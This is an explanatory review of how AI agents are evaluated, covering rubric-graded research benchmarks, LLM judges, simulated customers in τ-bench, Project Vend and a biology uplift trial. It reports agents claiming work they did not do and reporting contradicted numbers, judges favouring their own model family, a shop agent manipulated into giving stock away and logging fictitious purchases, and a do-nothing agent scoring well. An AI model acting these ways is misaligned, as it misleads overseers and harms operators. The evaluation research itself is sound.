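Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity, many for more than one reason. In 90 of these, the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

Finding such faults takes more than reading the paper. In the SNAP task, Claude Fable 5 first reported that its method ran 1.6 times as fast as SNAP, but it had used eight processor threads for its own method and one for SNAP. It later noticed the mistake, measured again, and found an advantage of only about 8%.

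The zeros for sufficiency are less informative than they look. The researchers found that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, while the other 52 failed only for other reasons, such as an incomplete analysis or a departure from the required protocol. A strict rule that requires passing every item is also hard to satisfy when a rubric has many items. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.62% of the items about the research direction. At that rate, its chance of passing all the items on a rubric with 20 of them would be about 3% (0.8362²⁰) if the items were independent.

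The scoring also discards partial credit that a scientist had asked for. One chemistry task was to reduce how often a training method runs a computationally intensive calculation. The scientist wanted a fivefold cut to earn full credit and a twofold or threefold cut to earn some, so that partial success would not count as failure. But an item passes only if it gets the highest rating. In another task, Claude Fable 5 trained its model with three random seeds, which met the specification's minimum but not the rubric's top rating, so the item failed.

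Lee and colleagues don't report testing a human scientist's follow-up under these rules. Some published papers would probably fail too, if only because the rules require files and records that journals don't usually ask for, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. Of the agents' 135 submissions, 128 fell short on these requirements. The integrity results are more troubling, because a paper that reports work nobody did is unacceptable under any standard.

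### A judge that was also a contestant

The judge is itself an agent, which can open a submission's code and logs as well as its paper. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three people checked the work separately, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of judgements. They then debated until they agreed. An agent judge matched their consensus about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ordinary language-model judge.

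*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as the judge. The judge read each submission four times, and an item passed only if GPT-6 Astra passed it in at least three of those readings. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems tested and had the most integrity passes, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

This raises a worry about self-preference, the tendency of a model to grade its own work, or that of related models, too generously. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the FrontierPhysics submissions, it was more lenient with those from its own model family. Self-preference can arise without favouritism, since a model that misses an inconsistency while writing a paper may miss it again while grading.

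Self-preference can't explain why no submission was valid, since GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 of its own. But it could have affected the ranking, and the two checks Lee and colleagues ran on the judge don't settle whether it did.

In the first, the author of each original paper read three follow-ups, one each from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without knowing which agent had written which. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms. They then counted how many of these the rubric addressed, and how often the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist on those:

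| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Judge agreed, where addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its direction | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses that a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The first row is impressive, but the test is fairly easy. The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that marked every item as failed would agree with every criticism. The test would need to include some good papers to show whether the judge can recognise one. The scientists had also helped write the conditions they were, in effect, checking.

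This check included no papers from GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the judge overlooked faults in its own work. Lee and colleagues also report only combined agreement figures. Separate figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models might have shown whether the judge was lenient towards OpenAI's models in general.

The second check compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 as judges by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude, so Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge. Claude graded individual items more consistently, but its inconsistencies were more often on items that decided whether a submission passed.

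A judge that always favours its own papers would also be consistent, so this check doesn't detect self-preference either. It does show that the choice of judge matters. GPT-6 Astra found none of the 52 submissions both honest and complete. Claude's four readings differed on this for 21.2% of them, so about 11 submissions each passed both conditions in at least one reading. For one submission, the readings also differed on whether it met all three conditions, so Claude apparently judged it valid at least once, while GPT-6 Astra found no valid submissions.

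The next step is to compare the scores that the two judges gave each agent. If GPT-6 Astra's lead on integrity shrank when Claude did the grading, self-preference by one judge or the other would be a likely reason. Lee and colleagues may already have the data, since both judges graded the same submissions, but they publish only how often each judge agreed with itself. Until someone makes that comparison, the finding that most agents' papers are untrustworthy is better supported than the order of the top three.

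### What a rubric makes repeatable

Grading all 135 submissions took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each. Another team can test a new agent without asking the scientists to read anything, and the agent will have to meet the same written conditions as the first nine. Anyone who disputes a grade can point to the rubric item that decided it, which is harder with a reviewer's overall score.

Repeating the test still depends on the judge model. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-6 Astra, later teams will need a different judge, and the comparison with Claude suggests that some grades would change. Each paper's rubric also records the standard of a single author. A second specialist might have set different conditions for the same direction, but the benchmark can't show how different they would be.

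A grade can also change when the web pages used to check an answer change. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. The success criteria are fixed in advance, but the agent is free to choose its answer. Part of the grading compares the agent's claims with the live web pages it cites. When the researchers graded the same outputs again, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices and other details on the pages had changed. Grading against saved copies of the pages would have kept the scores steady, but it would have credited recommendations that a user could no longer follow.

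EverydayBench also has a more forgiving pass rule. An output passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3 out of 5. The best agents passed 54.55% of the tasks. Much of the difference from the zeros in *Into the Unknown* must come from the difficulty of research, but some of it probably comes from the pass rule, which lets good work pass despite a minor fault.

### What nobody thought to write down

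A rubric can give credit only for results its writers foresaw. Suppose an agent working on the SNAP task failed to learn a better descriptor but discovered why the hand-designed one works so well. Physicists might find this more interesting than the improvement the scientist asked for, but the agent would still fail the rubric items on accuracy and data efficiency. An original author who read the finished paper, as in the shadow evaluations, could give credit for the unexpected finding.

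The scientists did anticipate some negative results. About half of the directions are exploratory, such as finding out where a theory fails, and have no single number to improve. The chemistry rubric gives some credit to a paper that establishes why larger savings are impossible. But someone still had to think of these outcomes beforehand. Lee and colleagues audited 64 runs and faulted the agent in 21 of them for narrowing the task without permission, although they concede that such changes can be reasonable in research.

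Rubrics are also poor at measuring qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define. One scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or guide the reader through its findings, and Lee and colleagues doubt that any rubric item could capture this. They suggest turning some of the scientists' later criticisms into new items. That would improve the rubric, but the new items would be based on what particular agents had done, and graders would have to regrade the old submissions before comparing them with new ones.

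### GDPval: experts, or a model that imitates them

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judge work by a standard that is not written down. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. For each public task, experts in the same occupation rank unlabelled work by AI models and a human professional. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts prefer its work to the human's, sometimes with ties included.

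This design supplies the human comparison that *Into the Unknown* lacks, and it lets experts reward good ideas that nobody had listed. It also takes a lot of expert time. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model at an average of more than an hour each. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

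To make grading cheaper, OpenAI trained a model to imitate the experts' choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The automatic grader comes close to human agreement, but that agreement is modest, since two people picking winners at random would agree about half the time. EverydayBench shows a similar pattern with written criteria. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its judge scored 0.628 against human graders, and the humans scored 0.642 against each other.

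Expert and model graders can have similar rates of agreement without being interchangeable. If experts disagree because of individual taste, their differences partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a model grader that undervalues something will do so every time. In GDPval, experts especially liked the appearance of Claude Opus 4.1's work and the accuracy of GPT-5's, so a grader that gave too little weight to layout could change which model came first. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard their automatic grader as a full substitute. Because of its limitations, they don't offer it for every public task.

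The 66% figure applies only to OpenAI's own grader. GDPval-AA, the variant graded entirely by a language model, is a separate test, and its grader may agree with experts more or less often. Testing this would require giving that grader the comparisons that experts have already judged and reporting the results separately for each AI developer to reveal any self-preference.

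## Customer-service tests in which a model plays the customer

GDPval-AA uses a language model for grading, while τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, use one in place of a person during the run itself. Both τ benchmarks test customer-service agents, which need a customer to talk to. That customer is a simulated user, a language model that plays the human the tested system deals with. Without it, a person would have to play the customer in every conversation.

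τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents for this kind of work. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, gives the example of data roaming. The agent can't switch it on from a distance, so it has to explain how, and the simulated user then makes the change.

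### One episode, from instructions to score

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, follows a τ²-bench episode in which a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation:

1. The simulated user receives hidden instructions about why the customer is getting in touch and what the customer wants. The agent doesn't see them.
2. The agent receives the airline's policy and a set of tools. Some tools look up data, while others change the airline's database. The policy doesn't allow this cancellation.
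3. The simulated user asks the agent to cancel. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation without establishing that the policy's conditions hold. The conversation ends politely.
4. A program compares the final database with the correct one, in which the reservation still exists. The two differ, so the agent fails.

Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the total refund. τ-bench checks this by searching the agent's messages for the expected text (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

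The scoring program is an ordinary verifier, but the conversation is harder to classify because the customer's replies depend on what the agent says. In one retail task, the customer has hidden instructions to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The customer should therefore reply differently to an agent that reports the keyboard is unavailable than to an agent that finds it.

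The hidden instructions are scripted input, since the simulated customer gets the same ones for every agent. The customer's replies depend on the particular agent, as bespoke input does, but no human writes them during the test. The benchmark therefore falls between evaluator-dependent and evaluator-independent evaluation. Another laboratory can repeat it without outside staff, but needs the same simulated customer, whose wording may still vary between runs.

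Simulated users cost little, so evaluators can repeat every conversation and measure consistency. *τ-bench* reports pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. On the airline leaderboard in the *τ-bench* code repository, the best listed agent, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 46.0% for one attempt and 22.5% for four. If it had the same 46% chance on every task, the figure for four attempts would be 4.5% (0.46⁴), so it must succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. The variation between attempts can come from the agent or the simulated user.

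### What a rerun has to freeze

A team that wants to rerun the test needs the same tasks, databases, policies and scoring code. It also has to freeze three parts of the simulated user:

- The model version. A dated name such as `gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14` identifies one version, while a general name may later refer to an updated model.
- The prompt. This includes the general directions for playing a customer as well as the hidden instructions for each task.
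- The sampling settings. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, and settings such as temperature control how often it makes an unlikely choice.

Im used a fixed version of the benchmark's code and prompts, dated model versions and recorded random seeds, and reported the date and time in the simulated world. These settings reproduced the average score much better than the outcomes of individual conversations. In a check on the 50 airline tasks, Im ran the standard agent and then the same agent inside extra software that was meant to change nothing, with the same model and seed. The average score was 36% both times, but seven tasks succeeded only in the first set-up and seven others only in the second.

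Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK government publishes, includes a rerun of τ²-bench with GPT-5 as the agent and a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 62.5% on the official leaderboard. The scores were closer in retail (82.5% in the rerun and 81.6% on the leaderboard) and telecom (93.9% and 95.8%). The airline difference is smaller than the rerun's standard error of 7.1 points, so chance could explain it. The settings also differed. In the rerun, GPT-5 attempted each task once with no message limit, while the leaderboard scores average four attempts of up to 100 messages each.

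Freezing a version works only while the model is available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in the original τ-bench experiments, but Anthropic had retired it. They also measured what happens when someone substitutes another model. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, they changed only the model playing the customer in the 115 retail tasks:

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
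|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A team that updated its simulated user from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore see an unchanged agent's score rise by about nine points. The newer model may express the customer's requests more clearly, or its training data may have included the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, scores from before and after the update aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old agents with the new simulated user.

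### Real people in the customer's place

In two studies from 2026, people instead of a model played the customer, with the same instructions, agent and scoring program. In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also tested 31 simulated users.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 451 people in the US | Nine groups of about 40 (one had 22) from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
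| Tasks | All 165 | 18 retail tasks |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested were easier customers than people were. In a task about returning an air purifier, a participant answered a request for identification with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. People left the agent with more to work out. Across all tasks, 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

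However, weaknesses in the agent don't explain the whole gap. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. If a participant misreads the instructions and returns the wrong item, the conversation fails the database check even if the agent does exactly what the participant asks. Role-playing therefore adds a source of failure that is absent from real customer service, where customers may explain their wishes badly but don't have to learn them from a sheet of instructions.

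Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the conversations for poor role-playing and kept only those that passed. This removes some of the poor role-playing, but it may also remove conversations with the kind of confused or impatient customers an agent would meet in practice.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. They sorted the tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five simulated runs. With US participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with no simulated successes and 39.0% of the time on tasks with three. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since GPT-4o may have failed all five runs of a task by chance. A fresh set of simulated runs with the same prompt would have shown how much of the difference came from using people.

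Neither study can show whether people would rank agents differently, because each used only one agent with its participants. The closest evidence is from *EIBench* (2026), which tests a different skill: how well models handle a user's emotions. It compares rankings from two simulated users with a ranking based on human judgements. The simulated users' rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with each other (1 means the same order), but only 0.82 and 0.70 with the human ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 were several places lower in the human ranking. Two simulated users can evidently share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

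Changes in ranking matter most when agents' scores are close, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page already lists the benchmark as saturated. *GAUGE* (2026) found a related problem with model judges. Their ranking of 25 agents closely matched a ranking by verifiable results overall, but it became unreliable among strong agents of nearly equal quality. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare all the agents, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

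### How an agent that does nothing scored 38%

An agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because of how the benchmark checks the database. Some customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. Refusals and empty responses both leave the database unchanged, so the program counts either as a success. Zhu and colleagues point out that this agent can't look up a booking or interpret a ticket rule, yet it scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

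A better simulated user would not have helped, because the program does not test whether the customer received an answer. The rule would need to require evidence that the agent checked the booking or explained the refusal.

Later versions have fixed many tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and points to a version without these faults. Sierra's τ³-bench, released in March 2026, includes a broad set of fixes from the community. But an agent that does nothing can still pass a task with a corrected answer key if the right answer is to change nothing.

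Im writes that τ²-bench scores an agent by comparing both the final database and a list of required actions with the answer key. A silent agent would fail a refusal task if the list required it to look something up first. But nobody seems to have published the score of a do-nothing agent on τ²-bench or τ³-bench, so it is too early to call the problem solved.

### Judges that read the conversation

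A company that deploys an agent usually has no answer key for its customers' requests, so it may ask a language model to read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Im tested this practice on 2,160 τ²-bench episodes. They covered 90 airline and retail tasks, two agent models, four arrangements of safety checks and three repetitions. Im compared four ways of scoring them:

- the benchmark's own program
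- a model judge that reads the transcript
- the same judge with the company's policy as well
- a "boundary evaluator", a simple program that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred

The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes when it judged them twice, but agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the program failed.

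To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. They confirmed 11 "premature commitments", in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, as in the cancelled reservation. They also found 55 episodes that were correct in every respect. Im then gave several judges the full transcripts:

| Scoring method | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
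|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's program | 0 | 9 |

Only the two GPT-4.1 judges, therefore, passed 9 to 11 of the 11 premature commitments. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than they did without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but was so strict that it also failed most of the correct episodes.

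The boundary evaluator's perfect result largely reflects how Im defined a premature commitment. An episode counted as one if the labellers judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key did not require. The boundary evaluator checks for exactly such changes, so it could hardly miss one. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The benchmark's program caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the boundary evaluator caught 24. Most of the errors that the boundary evaluator missed were changes with the wrong content or timing. It would also pass the silent agent on every task that required no change.

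Eleven is a small number of cases, and the human labels also have limits. Im and a colleague labelled the episodes. They disagreed about policy compliance in 35% of them at first, and in about 26% after discussing the criteria. They settled the remaining cases together.

### What the designer of the simulated user decides

When a model plays the customer, the test no longer depends on a person who might tire after many conversations or give a favoured agent an extra hint during the run. The designer must still decide how patient the customer is and how much it reveals without being asked, but now does so for every agent at once, by choosing a model and writing a prompt. If the simulated customer is too helpful, every laboratory that uses it will get scores that are too high.

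The designer also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which customers the test represents. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as with the simulated user. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. A company relying on the simulated score would estimate the agent's performance reasonably well for the first group but overestimate it for the second.

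Telling the model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On a set of 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and an overall measure of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Giving the model information about individual users may work better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with real ones in maths tutoring and document writing, and Zhou and colleagues report that adding user profiles brought its results closer to human ratings.

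τ²-bench's telecom tasks give the designer even more influence, because the simulated user has to carry out the agent's instructions. A more capable model might find the roaming setting after a vague explanation that would leave many customers lost. Upgrading the simulated user could then raise the agent's score without making its explanations any clearer.

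## How results vary with the people involved: a shop agent and a laboratory trial

τ²-bench gives every agent the same simulated customer. In Project Vend, a version of Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop for real customers, who asked for whatever they liked and could keep anything the agent gave away. Late in 2025 the shop was making money in Anthropic's own offices while journalists at the Wall Street Journal were getting free stock from it. A laboratory trial held that summer also relied on people who differed widely, but its researchers had planned for those differences and could estimate how far chance might have affected the result.

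### The shop from spring to December 2025

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers roughly the first month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, acted as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge. The agent lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave some items away and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online.

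Anthropic concedes that its employees were not typical customers, since they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same behavior at seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Customers at each site usually tried to fool the agent several times a day. Andon Labs accepted a less realistic test in exchange for free safety testing. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

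Customers could also improve the results. Andon Labs found that agents did better when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded them of the profit goal. One agent cut the price of everything to $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own estimate, it had taken on about $493,000 in costs for $40 in revenue. After someone asked whether this was viable, which less scrupulous customers might not have done, the agent sought guidance from Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

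The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a business that was doing better. Anthropic had upgraded the model and added a customer database, better tools for checking prices and a second agent to act as chief executive. It had also opened shops in New York and London. As the changes accumulated, "weeks with negative profit margin were largely eliminated." According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows large losses in April and May and a profit every week from October.

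In mid-November, Anthropic let the Journal's newsroom try the shop for three weeks. The journalist Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, stocked the machine and recorded what was in it. The first version followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues used it. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, it cut all its prices to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The second version took over after a week and refused price cuts for a while, but then it also made everything free.

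### What differed besides the customers

The contrast is striking, but the shops had different customers and also differed in several other ways:

| | Anthropic's offices from October | Journal, first version | Journal, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supporting agents | A chief executive and a merchandise designer | None | A chief executive |
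| Duration | Almost three months, after a long period of adjustment | One week | About two weeks |
| Customers | Staff in three cities, many of them tired of pressing for deals | Nearly 70 journalists, new to the agent | The same journalists, with a week's practice |
| Incentives | Snacks and merchandise, with less novelty in fooling the agent | An invitation to test the agent, and free goods | The same |
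| Reported result | A profit every week | Stock given away | Stock given away again |

The model version can't explain much of the gap between Anthropic's offices and the second version at the Journal, because Anthropic had probably moved to Sonnet 4.5 by then too. Differences in the set-up could explain more. The Decoder reports that the merchandise agent at Anthropic designed custom products, and that the best seller, a branded stress ball, had a profit margin of more than 40%. Anthropic also combined the profits from all its locations, so strong sales in one office could have hidden losses in another.

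The longer period gave Anthropic time to revise its prompts as problems appeared, and its staff could step in when the agents made mistakes. One employee stopped them from signing an illegal contract to lock in the price of onions. Another time, the shop agent announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision. Anthropic says that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", but it does not say how many times people intervened, whereas CRUX did for the iPhone app. The weekly profits therefore reflect the work of both the agents and the people who helped them.

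The effects of length of use and number of customers are also hard to separate. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that the agent lost track of its goals because its context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, had filled up. The window fills over time, and it fills faster with seventy people than with a handful.

Anthropic approached the Journal deliberately, because its own staff had become less interested in fooling the agent and it wanted an adversarial setting that it did not control. The journalists' success is good evidence that determined customers could still defeat the improved shop, but not that an ordinary office would.

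The most informative comparison is between the two versions at the Journal, because the customers were the same. A better model and a chief executive did not stop the journalists from getting free stock. But the journalists had also had a week to practise, so this comparison can't show how much the upgrades helped.

Anthropic's own improvement is no easier to explain. After the chief executive arrived, the agents offered about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items, but they tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, and gives more credit to a rule that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It says the business also benefited because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. Since these changes happened over the same months, we can't tell how much of the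 profit came from better software and how much from customers asking for fewer deals.

The nearly 70 journalists all used one shop, so when one of them got the agent to drop its prices, everyone else got free goods too. Each version at the Journal therefore provides only one observation of whether the shop makes money. To measure the effect of the customers, Anthropic would have needed to run the same version in many offices of each kind, for the same length of time and with the same rules about when staff could help.

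*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a third group, about 25 journalists at Fortune, tried to break a later Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent refused their improper requests, but it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and bought everything the night before. It resisted pressure better than the agent at the Journal, but it was also a newer system with a different job, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the people involved. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the agent became overwhelmed when many people made requests at once. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of customers in a test, or at least report it.

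Petersson also said of the original vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an interest in the claim, and nobody seems to have run a comparable shop with a human manager and the same customers. Lichtenberg describes the premise of the experiment as "no human input", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of how much help its agents needed.

### Assigning 153 novices at random

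In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. The models already did well on written biology questions, which had raised fears that they could help amateurs misuse biology. The beginners were the subject of the test, and the researchers wanted to know how much better they would do with the models than without them.

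The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. All 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff gave no technical help with the five tasks. Three of these tasks made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

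Some of the participants were surely more dexterous, patient or knowledgeable than others. If they had chosen their own group, keen students might have preferred the models, and the researchers could have mistaken their enthusiasm for an effect of the technology. Random assignment prevents this. Let *Y*(1) be a participant's result with the models and *Y*(0) the same person's result without them. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but nobody can observe both. Because chance alone decides who gets the models, the two groups are alike on average, and

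average result with models − average result without models

is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

Having many participants matters because a few gifted people could easily land in the same group of five and skew its results, but are unlikely to do so in a group of more than 70. This works only if participants' results are independent. Each novice worked alone, so one person's failure didn't affect anyone else's result, whereas the journalists shared one shop. Statisticians can calculate how large the remaining chance differences are likely to be.

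The researchers also registered the main outcome beforehand, which stopped them from searching the results for a more favourable one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, but the participants knew whether they could use a language model, and this may have affected their effort.

The researchers changed two of the trial's rules after it began. On the second day, they relaxed a requirement for moving on to later tasks because few participants could meet it. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one core task, while they still didn't know who was in which group. Both changes applied to everyone. They may have affected how many people succeeded, but the researchers could not have used them to favour the group with the models.

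A test can therefore involve people without its result depending on which particular people take part. Another laboratory could recruit different novices from a similar population and expect a similar result, within the margin of error. The population matters because the researchers recruited all the participants in the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it can't make them representative of everyone who might use a model in a laboratory.

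### Four completions against five

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

which means that the group with models was about a fifth less likely to finish. But if just two more of its members had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have seemed to help. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

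The researchers had expected more completions. They had planned for rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 people compared with 14. A sample of 150 would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the rates, predicting 27.0% and 12.0%.

Given the completion rate without models, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a statistical power of only 36% if the models doubled a participant's odds of finishing. This means it had a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate to about 12%. If the models had tripled the odds, the power would have been 73%. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that the models made no difference.

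To get more from the data, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the results with cautious starting assumptions. It pools all five tasks while allowing for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill:

| Estimate | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval | Planned before the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes |
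| Core sequence, from the Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | No |
| A typical task, from the Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | No |

The estimate for the core sequence rises from below 1 to above 1 because the statistical model also uses results from the individual tasks. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest contribution probably came from growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. Under the statistical model, the probability that language models help with a typical task is 85.5%. This is moderate evidence of a benefit, but the interval still includes no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished.

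Counting partial progress also helped, because a success condition that counts only finished work can miss that one group got further than the other. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. But someone worried about misuse may care mostly about the final step, and the trial provides little evidence about that.

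The participants also differed widely in how they used the models. Some hardly used them, one used 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The trial estimates the effect of giving ordinary beginners access to the models, not the best that a skilled user could achieve. Hong and colleagues accept that it may underestimate what more proficient novices could do and warn against treating the result as a worst case for biosecurity.

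### The case for measuring what people achieve with a system

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that experiments of this kind should be a standard part of safety testing. A benchmark can show that a model gives a correct answer, but not that a person could use that answer. Red teaming has a similar gap, because it often ends when the model produces something harmful, and testers rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine.

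The laboratory trial offers some support for this argument. The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but they did not produce the large improvement that the researchers had planned to detect. One reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. However, the trial's interval is wide enough to include a fairly substantial benefit.

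Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring the same three scores as in centaur evaluations: people alone with their usual tools (*H*), the AI system alone (*A*) and both together (*HA*). Two ratios describe the result:

uplift = *HA* / *H*

synergy = *HA* / max(*H*, *A*)

Suppose beginners score 10 alone, a model scores 60 alone, and beginners with the model score 60. The uplift is 6 (60/10), which is alarming if the task is dangerous. The synergy is only 1 (60/60), because the beginners added nothing to the model's work. Without testing the model alone, researchers could mistake this result for successful collaboration. The laboratory trial had no model-only group, since a chatbot can't do bench work by itself.

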